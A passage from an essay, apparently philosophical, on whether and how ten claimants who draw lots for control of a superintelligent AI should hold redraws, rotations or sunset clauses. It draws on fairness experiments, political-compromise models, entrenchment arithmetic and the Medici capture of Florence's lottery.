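The subjects in this experiment had nothing to gain, which suggests that demands for another draw need not be selfish. The nine losers of a control draw might therefore find sympathy among people who took no part in it. But the subjects were choosing for others, whereas A would be judging a request to give up power and B a request to gain it. Andreoni and colleagues say they do not know whether people with a direct stake would keep switching standards or settle on whichever suited them.

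Players did have a stake in an earlier experiment by Trautmann and van de Kuilen, described in *Process fairness, outcome fairness, and dynamic consistency*. Andreoni and colleagues report that these players revised their choices only moderately often, and that it is hard to tell why, because a player who revises may be acting on fairness, self-interest or a new belief about what the other player will do.

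The stakes may matter too. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) found that people often oppose tossing a coin even when they agree that no argument favours either option, and that they find it especially inappropriate in matters of life and death. People who happily redraw for $10 might therefore be less willing to redraw for control of a superintelligent AI, or might object even to the first draw.

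The laboratory revisions were also easier than a transfer of power would be, because no family had received the money or made plans around it. By the time anyone asked A to give up control, A might have used it for years, and other people might have come to depend on A's decisions.

Finally, the families were competing for a single donation, so the loser had no second prize to ask for. The experiment therefore didn't test how people would respond to a loser who would let the winner keep the first prize and wanted only a chance at the next.

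### The same good or the next one

Suppose the mother has another treat the next day, and Ben asks her to toss a coin for it. She can no longer answer that he had his chance, because that chance was for yesterday's treat. Abby has already eaten that one, so a new toss takes nothing from her.

The same applies to control of an AI. If the ten draw for one year of control and A wins, a second draw for that year would undo a fair result. Once A has served the year, a draw for the following year awards something nobody has won yet. This is a redraw, a new lottery for the next period of control, held after the earlier result has been carried out. It leaves everyone's chance of controlling the AI in the first year at exactly 10%.

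A mother who takes history into account can agree to a toss for the second treat without contradicting what she told Ben the day before. She might even skip the toss and give the treat to Ben, because Abby has already had one. A mother who cares only about outcomes, but wants them to be equal, should certainly give it to him.

Le Blevennec distinguishes having a good reason to complain from having a complaint based on a claim. If two sailors are drowning and one loses a fair lottery for the only buoy, he has every reason to beg the captain for it, because he wants to live. But on her view he has no complaint based on a claim, because nobody owes him the buoy. This distinction helps separate a sore loser, who would benefit from another draw but isn't owed one, from someone with a fresh claim.

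### If A won control for ever

The distinction is easy to apply to one-year terms but harder to apply to a permanent award, because A has already won every future year. Suppose control will matter for a century, and after 20 years B asks for a draw for the remaining 80. A could reply that this is the same as Ben's request, since the prize was the whole century and B lost it fairly.

Le Blevennec's argument gives A some support. She imagines a sailor who wins a sound buoy in a lottery, but the captain throws him a defective one and gives the sound one to the loser. Both survive, but she thinks the winner may still complain, because the lottery was for a specific good and he did not get it. If the ten drew for permanent control, 20 years of control is less than A won.

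A can also object that almost any lasting good can be divided into periods. Suppose a patient loses a coin toss for a kidney but survives on dialysis. Ten years later, few people would think she could ask for a new toss for the kidney's remaining years, though she still needs it as much as the winner does.

Finally, A can ask whether B would have offered a redraw after winning. The table shows each claimant's expected years of control under three rules, calculated before the first draw. Every redraw includes all ten names.

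| Rule | A's expected years | Expected years for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps control for the century | 10 | 10 |
| Redraw after 20 years, whoever won | 10 | 10 |
| Redraw after 20 years only if A won | 2.8 | 10.8 |

A redraw that applies to every winner is as fair ex ante as a permanent award, but one that applies only to A is very unfair to A. If B would have kept control for the whole century after winning, B is in effect asking for the third rule.

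B has an answer to each of these points. Whatever the ten announced, 80 years of control remain unused. If the mother had said the winner of the first toss would get every treat from then on, Ben would have had the same chance as Abby. But if he asked for a treat ten years later, "you had your chance" would sound much less convincing. Her announcement would have turned many goods into one prize without giving any reason to do so.

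The kidney is different partly because the recipient doesn't use it to govern the person who lost. If A stays in control, A will keep making new decisions about B's life, and their originally equal claims give A no special right to make them. Taking the kidney back would also require an operation that puts the recipient's life at risk, whereas A would lose power by stepping down but could otherwise live as B does.

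B can support a claim of good faith by proposing a redraw that would bind every later winner, including B. That doesn't prove that B would have made the same offer after winning, but B's motives matter less if all ten could have accepted the proposal before the draw. If B asked for limited terms at the time and A refused, A can hardly call the later request opportunistic.

B's case for another draw seems stronger if control can safely change hands and the ten never had a real choice between a permanent prize and a limited one. The first draw then gives A a good claim to the years already served but a much weaker claim to the years ahead. A's case for keeping control is stronger if all ten understood the difference, could have chosen limited terms, and still preferred a small chance of permanent control. B then gave up any claim to later years in exchange for that chance, and would be a sore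 loser to ask for them back. If nobody can take control away from A without disaster, B may still regret the result, but another draw would serve no purpose.

What the ten thought they were drawing for may also limit A's claim. If the AI becomes a thousand times more powerful by year 20, A controls something very different from the system the ten drew for. Le Blevennec's point about specific goods would then count against A, who won the system they had in mind but not necessarily everything it became.

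### New claimants and old losers

Even if the original ten freely agreed to a permanent prize, they could give up only their own claims. Business Halacha, a website on Jewish commercial law, cites a Talmudic rule about two brothers who divide their inheritance by lot. If a third, unknown brother appears later, the lottery is void and they must hold it again. People who reach adulthood after the control draw are like the third brother, although the original ten could have foreseen their arrival.

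It does not follow that B should take part in a new draw. Le Blevennec discusses Gerard Vong's case of two sailors who fall overboard and draw lots for one buoy. Before the captain can throw it to the winner, two more fall in. Vong thinks all four should enter a new lottery with equal chances, since the first loser still needs the buoy. Broome objects that this ignores the first winner's success. Le Blevennec agrees and would leave the first loser out, because that sailor has already had a fair chance at the buoy. The first winner would get a 50% chance in the second lottery and each newcomer 25%. Over the two lotteries together, each of the four sailors would then have a 25% chance.

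Suppose that by year 20 there are ten new claimants, each with a claim equal to those of the original ten. If the next 80 years are part of the good that A won, Le Blevennec's method would give A a 50% chance of keeping control and each newcomer a 5% chance. B and the other eight losers would have no chance, so B could be right that there should be another draw and still be excluded from it. If those years are a new good, nobody has yet had a chance at them, and all twenty claimants should enter the draw with a 5% chance each.

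## Fixed terms, redraws and sunset clauses: what they restore

A and B would have much less to argue about if the ten had agreed before the first draw that nobody could win control for good. They would then have needed a rule for what happens when a term ends. Assume for now that every holder leaves on time, although someone who commands a superintelligent AI might refuse. Suppose also that control matters for a century and that each term lasts ten years. The ten could choose among four designs:

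- Independent redraws: all ten names go into every draw.
- Redraws without past winners: winners sit out until all ten have held a term.
- Rotation: a single draw at the start sets the order in which the ten take turns.
- Sunset clause: one draw decides who holds the first term. That mandate ends on a set date unless the ten renew it, and they decide together what comes next.

| | Chance of holding a given term, judged before the first draw | Terms each claimant holds in the century | What a loser of the first draw can expect |
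|---|---|---|---|
| Independent redraws | 10% | 35% chance of none, 39% of one, 26% of more | A 61% chance of at least one later term |
| Redraws without past winners | 10% | Exactly one | A certain turn at an unknown time |
| Rotation | 10% | Exactly one | A certain turn on a known date |
| Sunset clause | 10% for the first term, unknown after that | At least one for the first winner, unknown for the rest | A say in what happens next |

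A permanent draw among ten claimants already gives each a 10% chance of control in any given year, so limited terms don't make the chances more equal. Independent redraws give losers a chance to win later, and many more than ten redraws bring the claimants' shares of time in control close to equal. Rotation guarantees equal shares, as do redraws that exclude past winners. A sunset clause restores only the freedom to decide again.

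### Whether past winners should draw again

Excluding past winners still gives everyone an equal chance of winning each term, judged before the first draw. With ten participants, each has a 9/10 chance of losing the first draw and then a 1/9 chance of winning the second, so the chance of winning the second is 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10. The same holds for every later term. The chances become unequal only after the first draw. If A wins it, A has no chance in the second and everyone else has 1 in 9.

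Most people seem to prefer excluding a previous winner from the next draw. In *Allowing repeat winners*, Huesch and Brady (2010) surveyed 261 members of a Duke University research pool about two consecutive raffles, each with ten players and a $50 prize. Respondents chose whether the winner of the first raffle should enter the second, answering once as if they were playing and once as if they were only watching, in random order. As players, 78% wanted to leave the winner out, and as spectators 75% did. About two-thirds wanted to leave the winner out both times.

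Each player can expect $10 on average whether or not the first winner may enter the second draw. If the winner may enter again, a player has an 81% chance of winning nothing, an 18% chance of $50 and a 1% chance of $100. If the winner is left out, the chances are 80% for nothing and 20% for $50. Leaving the winner out reduces the variance from 450 to 400 (in squared dollars) and raises the chance of winning something by one percentage point. Most respondents who wanted this rule still gave better odds as their reason. Respondents mentioned fairness more often when they imagined watching than when they imagined playing. Of the 195 who left the winner out as spectators, 71 mentioned it, compared with 25 of the 204 who did so as players.

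The answers were nearly the same whether or not respondents imagined playing, so Huesch and Brady lean towards concern for others as the explanation. They acknowledge that self-interest could also explain the answers, because each player knows that somebody else will probably win first. The prizes were hypothetical, the questions had no context and most respondents were students, so the survey is weak evidence about what people would want if the prize were power.

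Excluding past winners also matters more over ten draws than over two raffles. With ten entrants and ten draws, it raises each entrant's chance of ever winning from 65% to 100%. But it has a drawback here that it doesn't have in a raffle, because a holder who has learned to direct the AI well must give way to someone who has never done it.

Ten claimants can serve in about 3.6 million different orders. Over one round of ten terms, rotation and redraws that exclude past winners both make each order equally likely, but people learn the order at different times. Under rotation, the claimant in tenth place learns on the first day that her turn is 90 years away, too late for most adults. If the ten draw one name at a time, she can keep hoping for decades. When the order is published in advance, people can plan and exchange places, but everyone can also see whom to flatter or threaten next.

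If the ten keep the same order after the first round, everyone waits exactly nine terms between turns. If they draw a new order instead, the last holder of the old round has a 1 in 10 chance of serving two terms in a row, and the first could wait as many as 18 terms to serve again.

### Taking turns

In *Justice by Lottery*, Goodwin (1992) gives the most ambitious defence of redrawing. She begins with a fable about Aleatoria, a country that distributes most goods by lottery, including the right to have children. She argues that regularly reallocating goods at random, including political power, would be fairer and more democratic than what liberal democracies do now. The full scheme, which she calls a "total social lottery", aims to give everyone a fair chance of enjoying every kind of position for part of their lives, and a fair share of the unpleasant duties.

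Goodwin pairs the lottery with rotation. Ancient Athens did the same, drawing lots for most posts and generally not letting anyone hold the same one twice. Equality by Lot's *Rotation; The Stabilizer of Random Selection* quotes her explanation that rotation guarantees people a supply of things they want, while a lottery gives them surprise and risk, which she thinks they also want. She expects this combination to cause less resentment, because losers can tell themselves that their turn may come next time. She also expects rotation in public office to break up elites and spread political knowledge.

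People might reasonably want surprise in a lottery for flats in Chelsea, one of Goodwin's examples of something not everyone can have at once. It is hard to see why anyone would want it in control of an AI, so this part of her argument favours rotation for the ten. Goodwin would also secure everyone's basic needs and fill highly specialised jobs with suitable people before distributing the rest by lot or in turn. Directing a superintelligent AI might count as a specialised job, but no qualification would settle the ten's disagreement about what the AI should be for.

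Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, give a different reason for taking turns. They distinguish scarcity, where some people will never get the good, from a bottleneck, where everyone will get it but not at the same time. They argue that a lottery is best under scarcity, where the chance of getting the good should be distributed fairly, and a queue is best in a bottleneck, where waiting time should be. If a football club gave out season tickets by repeated lotteries, some fans could wait for decades while newcomers won immediately.

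Permanent control is scarce, but dividing it into fixed terms makes it a bottleneck, where all claimants who live long enough can have a turn, but not at once. This counts against independent redraws, which can keep passing over the same person. Lots are still a natural way to set the order of turns, because all ten claimants start waiting on the same day and a queue has no basis for ranking them. A queue becomes useful when new claimants come of age. They could join the end, so that whoever is tenth doesn't have to compete with them.

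Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues show in *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* that taking turns can be exactly fair when a group divides the same items in every round and the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people. Under those conditions, there is always a sequence of divisions that leaves nobody envying anyone else overall. The proof starts with any division of the items and has everyone pass their bundle to the next person in each new round, so that by the end everyone has held each bundle equally often.

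If the rounds can't be divided equally among the people, in some cases no sequence meets even the standard of proportionality, which requires each of *n* people to get at least 1/*n* of what she thinks everything is worth. For example, a hundred yearly terms divide equally among ten claimants, but if the AI became obsolete after 95 years, five claimants would have had ten terms and the other five nine.

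Equal turns can be wasteful, though. Suppose that looking after the AI involves two duties in each of ten rounds. The small duty is a burden of 1 for everyone. The large one is a burden of 10 for nine of the claimants but only 1 for J. Under rotation, everyone does each duty once. If J then takes A's large duty in exchange for J's small one, J's total burden stays at 2, A's falls from 11 to 2, and nobody else's changes. The other eight still bear 11 each, and now they envy A. Igarashi and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, with more than two people, avoiding envy can conflict with avoiding waste however many rounds there are. When the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of people, some allocation always avoids waste and gives everyone a proportional share. The ten would therefore have to decide whether holders may trade turns and duties, and how much envy they would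 accept in return.

### When early terms matter more

In this model an item is worth the same in every round. But control of an AI may be worth more in the first decade than in the tenth, because early holders make decisions that later ones inherit. If each decade matters 80% as much as the one before, and ten claimants each serve one ten-year term, the first holder gets 22% of the total stakes and the last gets 3%.

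Shorter terms make the shares much more equal. If the ten claimants rotate yearly and the importance of control declines at the same overall rate, the claimant who goes first gets 11% of the stakes and the one who goes last gets 9%. Reversing the order every second round narrows this to 10.1% and 9.9%.

No timetable for redraws helps if the first holder makes one decision that outweighs everything after it, such as how to distribute the star systems in MacAskill's example. The effective number of draws then stays close to one, so redraws would restore equal time in power but not equal influence. The ten could reduce the problem by forbidding early holders to make such decisions, but that would limit the power itself, not just how long anyone holds it.

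### What the prospect of another turn changes

Repeated lotteries affect who holds control and when, and the prospect of another draw may also change how people behave between draws.

The political scientist Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, imagines a country that tosses a coin at the end of every term to decide who governs. The winners take the larger share, up to a constitutional limit, and the losers get the rest. The losers might gain in the short run by rebelling, but they do better to wait if they have a good enough chance of winning later and the prize will be large enough. After a permanent draw, they have no such reason to wait. As in Florence, this explains why losers might comply, but it doesn't show that the draw treated them fairly.

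Holders may also behave better if they expect to lose power. *A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) models two political parties that must divide a pie of fixed size in every period, without end. The party in power decides the division and could take everything. Power shifts between the parties by chance, with probabilities that depend on each party's current strength. Neither can make a binding promise, but the party in power may still leave something for its rival, because it expects to lose power one day and wants the rival to share when that happens. If either party took the whole pie, this cooperation would collapse.

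A simplified version with ten claimants shows what this requires. Suppose the pie is what the AI produces in one term, and the benefit of a share is its square root, so the first tenth of the pie is worth more to a claimant than the last. Suppose also that each term counts for a fraction δ of the one before.

If every holder divides the pie equally, each claimant gets √0.1 ≈ 0.32 per term, which adds up to 0.32/(1 − δ). A holder who takes everything gets 1 immediately, but every later holder then does the same. With independent redraws, she can expect 0.1 in each later term, so taking everything is worth 1 + 0.1δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is better if δ is above about 0.76. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for other ways of passing on control.

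| How control passes on | Sharing pays if δ is above |
|---|---|
| The holder keeps control for ever | Never pays |
| The holder has a 50% chance of staying each term | 0.85 |
| Independent redraws | 0.76 |
| Rotation in a fixed order | 0.69 |

The length of the term matters because δ is the discount from one term to the next. Someone who values each year 3% less than the one before has a δ of 0.97 with yearly terms, which is enough for sharing under every design that ever replaces the holder. With ten-year terms her δ is 0.74, which is enough under rotation but not under independent redraws.

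Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, reach a similar conclusion in a richer model, where any number of groups also decide how much to work. They find that a secure ruler governs worse than an insecure one, whereas some economists had argued that he governs better because he expects to benefit from what he preserves. Other groups can reward or punish a group after it has left power, so it need not stay in power to have a stake in the future. Security mainly raises what a ruler can gain by breaking the understanding. More frequent changes of power do not necessarily benefit every group, they add.

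These results depend on conditions that the ten might not meet. If a claimant valued every extra bit of the pie as much as the one before, then in the simplified version she would never gain from sharing, which means giving up a large amount now to receive small amounts later. Some aims, such as C's religious law, may be impossible to share.

The series of terms must also have no known end. If it is set to stop after a century, the last holder has no successor to worry about and will take everything. The holder before that can foresee this and has no reason to hold back either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier holder, back to the first.

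The ability to borrow causes further trouble. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* examines parties that alternate in office and are tempted to overspend. It finds that stronger competition helps them restrain themselves when a government can't constrain later ones, but can destroy their compromise when governments can run up debt. A holder of the AI could similarly use up resources or commit them for centuries, leaving little to share with the next holder.

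Rules meant to restrain holders can backfire too. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of the paper by Dixit and his co-authors, reports that requiring a supermajority can lead to less compromise, possibly because it makes a breakdown less painful and so gives the parties less reason to avoid one. The ten would probably still want firm limits on what a holder may do, since a fanatic like J would not be interested in compromise.

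In the simplified version with independent redraws, more claimants make sharing harder. The threshold for δ with *n* claimants is √*n*/(√*n* + 1), which is 0.59 for two claimants and 0.76 for ten. *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009) finds the reverse for a legislature in which a simple majority can replace the existing division of benefits in each period. In larger legislatures of this kind, a compromise that benefits more than a bare majority is possible for a wider range of δ. With many claimants, letting them vote on the division may therefore work better than relying on each holder's restraint.

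### Lords and serfs who change places

Suppose holders do not share, but rotation works perfectly and each of the ten has absolute power for an equal time. McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, raises a doubt about arrangements like this by imagining a society of lords and serfs who change places, so that everyone spends as much of life in privilege as everyone else. This society is equal if equality is only about lifetime totals, yet many people would object to it. An egalitarian who agrees with them has to care about inequality between people at any given time.

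The objection applies under any of the timetables, because only one of the ten claimants decides at any given time. Shorter terms don't change that ratio, although a bad holder can do less harm in a day than in a decade.

Kappel, in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, disagrees about what the case shows. He argues that anyone who takes seriously the objection that lifetime equality permits great inequality at every moment should give priority to people who are badly off, instead of adding a concern for equality at each moment. Applied to the ten, his view makes the gap between A and B less important than how B fares while A is in control. There may be little to object to if B lives comfortably under A, but if B lives like a serf, it doesn't help B now that A will be a serf later.

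Another possible explanation is that the wrong lies in the serf's having to obey a master, whatever his standard of living. A later chance to be the master would not make up for that, and might only repeat the wrong with the roles reversed. Both explanations suggest that the ten should put more effort into limiting what a holder may do to the others than into perfecting the timetable. Rotation still helps, since nine people who will have a turn are better off than nine who never will.

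### Eight billion claimants

Taking turns is practical for ten claimants, but giving all 8 billion people alive a turn within 80 years would limit each turn to about a third of a second. With yearly draws instead, someone who lives through 80 of them has 80 chances in 8 billion of ever holding control, or one in a hundred million. Excluding past winners barely changes those odds, because there would be at most 79 of them.

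Control therefore remains scarce for individuals, in Hersch and Rowe's sense, even with yearly redraws. Each person still has an equal chance, but almost nobody can expect a share of control or reasonably hope for one. Having holders share control would be no more likely to help, because the threshold for δ in the simplified model rises to 0.99999.

Only groups can expect turns in control. If humanity formed ten blocs of 800 million people and held an independent draw each year, each bloc would hold control for an average of 8 years out of 80, with only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of never winning. But a bloc's turn is worth little to a member who disagrees with its decisions. If a tenth of the people in every bloc shared some minority view and each bloc decided by majority vote, 800 million people would never see their view prevail, however often control changed hands. Drawing one member of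 the winning bloc at random to decide would give that view a 10% chance of prevailing in each term, but it would also give fanatics a chance.

People would also have to agree on where one bloc ends and another begins. With one ticket per bloc, any bloc could double its chances by splitting in two. Tickets in proportion to population would prevent this, and would give large blocs more turns than small ones.

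### Mandates that expire

A sunset clause doesn't guarantee anyone a turn in control, so it works much the same way for ten claimants as for 8 billion. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests attaching one to every major new law or institution, perhaps lasting 20 years, to guard against lock-in. He thinks this makes most sense where people don't yet know enough to decide well, and gives as examples the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space and the governance of any national or international project to build AGI. He presents all the essay's ideas as potential actions that nobody has examined in depth.

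MacAskill quotes a precedent from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson took the figure from mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, most of the people who had consented to a law would be dead.

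A 19-year limit would take longer than it seems to help people born after a control draw. When the first mandate expired, hardly anyone born since the draw would be old enough to vote, and the new voters would be people who had been children when it was held. Nearly everyone born in the first two decades would have to wait for the second expiry, in year 38.

Jefferson's period is not unusually short compared with the lifespans of real constitutions. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of 16 years. Most of those constitutions failed, however, which is very different from undergoing a planned review. Still, the figure suggests that leaving out an end date may do less to make an arrangement last than its founders hope, at least while humans have to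 carry it out.

The clearest success that MacAskill cites is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. They began negotiating definitive ones in 1969, and these came into force in 1973. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped bring countries other than the United States on board. Similarly, B and the other claimants might accept a draw for ten years of control but refuse one for permanent control. But Intelsat's members were choosing how to run a satellite network, which none of them could have used to govern the others.

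The interim agreements took nine years to replace, which shows why the ten would need to settle in advance what happens if they can't agree when A's term ends. If A stays in control until they reach a new agreement, A gains by blocking one. If the AI shuts down, whoever minds that least has the most bargaining power. If the ten hold a redraw, each has a 10% chance of control, and under a unanimity rule nobody has to accept a deal worth less to her than that chance. Under majority rule, six of the ten could share control from then on and leave the other four with nothing. A sunset clause that leads to a majority vote could therefore give the losers less than an ordinary redraw would.

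MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. Measuring holders' terms this way might keep them comparable if AI were speeding up. But suppose the computing power available to the AI doubled every year, and each of ten holders could use as much computation as the first used in one year. All ten terms would be over in about three and a half years, and the last would take about 50 days. The stakes might be more equal, but people would have very little time to judge one holder's decisions before the next took over.

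Short terms have other drawbacks. If each handover took two months, yearly terms would waste a sixth of the century and ten-year terms less than 2%. Holders might neglect projects that would outlast their terms. Short terms can also delay agreements. *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* models parties that could always benefit from an immediate agreement, and finds that they may still delay for long periods if an election is near, but never if it is far enough away.

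Experience with elected governments suggests that terms of intermediate length work best. Przeworski reports that democracies have been most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. These countries had very different histories, and other causes of stability may partly explain the pattern. The right interval for controlling an AI could be quite different, since a holder might do in a month what a government does in five years.

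## Whether the holder can be made to give control back

All these timetables depend on holders leaving when their terms end, but someone who commands a superintelligent AI might prefer to stay. Entrenchment is any action by a temporary holder that prevents or rigs the next draw. How much the ten should worry about it depends on each holder's chance of succeeding and on whether some have a much better chance than others.

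### Small risks over many terms

Suppose each holder entrenches with probability *h*. The draws continue after *T* terms only if all *T* holders have left, which has probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. If *h* is 10%, that probability is 35% after ten terms and just under 10% after 22. The 10% is an assumption, not an estimate of how real holders would behave.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state should expect to end up in one. The draws have a chance of continuing for ever only if the risk shrinks from term to term, fast enough that the risks add up to a finite number. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every term, the sum is 20%, and the draws have about an 81% chance of never ending. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of lock-in escape velocity, which MacAskill (2025) also sets out in *Bootstrapping to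 viatopia*, but here it favours the draws instead of a ruler.

If the risk is instead 10% in the first term, half of that in the second, a third of the original 10% in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and somebody will eventually entrench. But there would still be a 47% chance that nobody had done so after 1,000 terms. For anyone who cares mainly about the next century, the size of the early risks matters more than whether their sum is finite.

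Even a low risk of entrenchment makes results much less equal, because one holder may take all the remaining terms. With ten independent draws for ten-year terms, the effective number of draws is ten if every holder leaves on time. It falls to about 7.6 if each holder has a 1% chance of entrenching, and to about 2.7 if the chance is 10%.

Shorter terms can make the draws safer or more dangerous, depending on where the risk comes from. The table uses an assumed risk of 10% for a ten-year term.

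| How the risk depends on the length of a term | Chance that the draws last a century with ten-year terms | Chance with one-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder has the same risk, however short the term | 35% | About 0.003% |
| The risk grows in proportion to time in power | 35% | 35% |
| The risk grows with the square of time in power | 35% | 90% |

The first row applies if the danger is in the handover itself, since yearly terms have ten times as many handovers as ten-year terms. The last row applies if entrenchment takes years of preparation. A human politician who has to win over generals and judges may need that long, but a superintelligent AI might need only days.

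### When some claimants are likelier to stay

If all ten have the same *h*, each has a 10% chance of becoming the permanent holder through entrenchment, just as in a permanent draw, though nobody knows when entrenchment will happen.

The chances become unequal if some claimants are more likely to entrench than others. In any term, claimant *i* wins with probability 1/*n* and then entrenches with probability *h*ᵢ, so the chance that *i* ends the series in that term is *h*ᵢ/*n*. If the winner doesn't entrench, the next term begins in the same position. The chance that *i* eventually ends the series is therefore *h*ᵢ divided by the sum of all the claimants' probabilities of entrenching.

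Suppose J would entrench half the time and each of the other nine only 1% of the time. J then becomes the permanent holder with probability 0.5/0.59, or about 85%, and each of the others with probability 1.7%. In a single permanent draw, J's chance would be 10%.

The next table compares what claimants can expect over a century. The redraws are independent and the terms last ten years.

| Arrangement | J's expected years | Expected years for each of the others | Chance that A ever holds control | Chance that J eventually holds it for good |
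|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent draw | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Redraws, and everyone leaves | 10 | 10 | 65% | 0% |
| Redraws, and each holder has a 10% risk | 10 | 10 | 46% | 10% |
| Redraws, and J has a 50% risk, the others 1% | 27 | 8.1 | 52% | 85% |

By the ex ante standard, the badly guarded redraws in the last row are less fair than the permanent draw they replace. All ten names are entered in every draw, but J can expect more than three times as many years of control as anyone else. A might still prefer these redraws, since they raise A's chance of holding control at some point from 10% to 52%, though A can expect about two fewer years of it. Someone who cared about what happens after the first century would find them less attractive.

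Rotation would make J more likely to entrench, although it gives the most equal results when every holder gives up control. Every claimant gets a turn under rotation, so J is certain to get one unless somebody else entrenches first. J's chance of entrenching within the first ten terms rises from 39% with independent redraws to 48% with rotation.

Safeguards that reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion delay permanent control without changing each person's chance of eventually taking it. If all ten risks fell to a tenth of their former size, J would still have an 85% chance of eventually taking control for good, but only about a 5% chance of doing so within ten terms. That would be a large improvement for people alive today. Safeguards that only scrupulous people respect would make J more likely to take control eventually than having no safeguards. If the other nine became ten times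 less likely to entrench themselves while J's risk stayed at 50%, J's eventual chance would rise to 98%.

The others might also change their behaviour once they understood the danger from J. If A held control and expected J to win it for good after a handover, A might keep control in self-defence. If all ten reasoned this way and their risks of keeping control rose to 50%, J's eventual chance would fall back to 10%, the same as everyone else's. But the series would last only two terms on average, which is very close to a single permanent draw.

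One way to lower the risk is to make leaving more attractive. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The argument is about why the United States might share the benefits of superintelligence with China, but it also applies to a holder deciding whether to leave. Suppose she values a share at its square root, and that trying to stay would get her the whole pie with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. She does better to leave if her guaranteed share is more than *p*². A tenth of the pie is enough if *p* is below about 32%, but if *p* is 90%, she needs more than 81%.

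Generous terms therefore work only if entrenchment is already difficult. Even then, they wouldn't work on a claimant like C, who wants the whole world to follow one religious law and would see little value in having only a tenth of it do so.

### The bags of Florence

From 1328, Florence filled its three highest offices by lot, and it repeated the draws for about a century before one family gained control of the process. The Signoria, a government of nine men, served for two months. Two councils advised it: the 12 Good Men, who served for three months, and the 16 standard-bearers of the militia companies, who served for four. Together, the three offices had 150 places to fill each year. The city reformed the system in 1343 after defeating Walter of Brienne, who had tried to make himself its lord.

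According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, officials kept the bags of approved names under lock and key in the church of Santa Croce, and opened the chest in front of the government. A notary then drew names until he had enough eligible men, passing over anyone who was dead, away from the city, too young, behind with his taxes or a recent office-holder. According to *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022), a man had to wait a year before returning to the same office and four months before taking another of the three. His relatives had to wait eight months.

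The hope of a later turn helped keep the peace, but so did other features of the lotteries. Elster adds that nobody knew who would govern next, so a rich faction could not bribe future officials in advance. Officials also used several generations of bags at once, which made it hard to blame a bad government on any particular selection of names.

The system had a drawback that the ten would face too. In the early fifteenth century, the historian Leonardo Bruni wrote that drawing lots had ended violent struggles over elections but had also put unworthy people in office. Once a man's name was in the bag, nothing he did could improve his chances, so he had less reason to behave well.

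A more serious weakness was that the draw could only be as fair as the choice of names in the bags. By about 1387, officials were drawing some members of the Signoria at random from a special small bag, for which people in power had chosen the names of trusted supporters of the regime.

### How the Medici took over the draw

In the 1420s, Florence went to war with Milan and then tried to conquer Lucca. In three years of that decade, it spent more than four times as much on mercenaries as in an average year of the decade before. Taxes and forced loans did not raise enough, so the city turned to rich citizens for voluntary loans. The banker Cosimo de' Medici lent about 156,000 gold florins between 1430 and 1432, more than two and a half times as much as the next largest lender. *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (Belloc, Galbiati and Drago, 2024) reports that his faction provided about half of all such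 credit.

In September 1433, Florence's government exiled Cosimo de' Medici for allegedly trying to manipulate the selection of officials. A year later, the lottery produced a Signoria that included men close to the Medici. Within its two-month term, this Signoria summoned an assembly of citizens, the assembly approved a special commission, and the commission recalled Cosimo and exiled his main opponent, Rinaldo degli Albizzi.

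Both factions may have bypassed the lottery soon after gaining power. The registers of the draws leave out the Signoria chosen in October 1433, just after Cosimo's banishment, and the one chosen in October 1434, just after his return. Brown University suggests that they might have been appointed.

The Medici did not abolish the lottery. They changed who controlled each step of it, as the table shows for the Signoria.

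| Step | Before 1434 | Under the Medici |
|---|---|---|
| Approving names | The three high offices and 80 citizens from the guilds and neighbourhoods | A special commission named by the three high offices |
| Filling the bags | Officials called *accoppiatori*, who had to follow the committee's decisions | *Accoppiatori* with wide discretion |
| Keeping the bags | The friars of Santa Croce | The *accoppiatori* |
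| Drawing the names | A notary | The notary and the *accoppiatori* |

Cosimo rarely held office himself. Someone watching the ceremony would still have seen an official draw names from a bag every two months.

### What the records show

Belloc and colleagues tested whether the Medici had biased the draws by combining records of office-holding from 1393 to 1479 with a list of the main families' loyalties in 1426. For each surname, they compared how often its members' names came up and how often everyone else's did. Before 1427, very few surnames came up unusually often or rarely. From 1427 to 1456, every surname of known loyalty that came up unusually often belonged to the Medici faction. From 1457 to 1479, the same was true, and every surname of known loyalty that came up unusually rarely belonged to the Medici's opponents.

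Measuring the share of offices that went to the most successful families would have missed this. That share hardly changed and may even have fallen, because the Medici brought in many newcomers. Between 1427 and 1456, 145 families that had held no office since at least 1393 filled about a fifth of the places. To detect a rigged series of draws, the ten would have to check whether the winners were allies of an earlier holder, as well as count how many different people had won.

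Belloc and colleagues then asked whether office made men richer. They ranked men by the value of their property in the tax assessments of 1427, 1457 and 1480, having digitised the 1457 assessment from 48 archive volumes. They compared men from the same neighbourhood who had similar guild status and had held similar offices. The table shows how much higher a man ranked for each extra term he had served.

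| Terms served | Year of wealth assessment | Extra places in the wealth ranking per term (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1393–1426 | 1427 | 1.1 |
| 1427–1456 | 1457 | 2.8 |
| 1457–1479 | 1480 | 4.5 |

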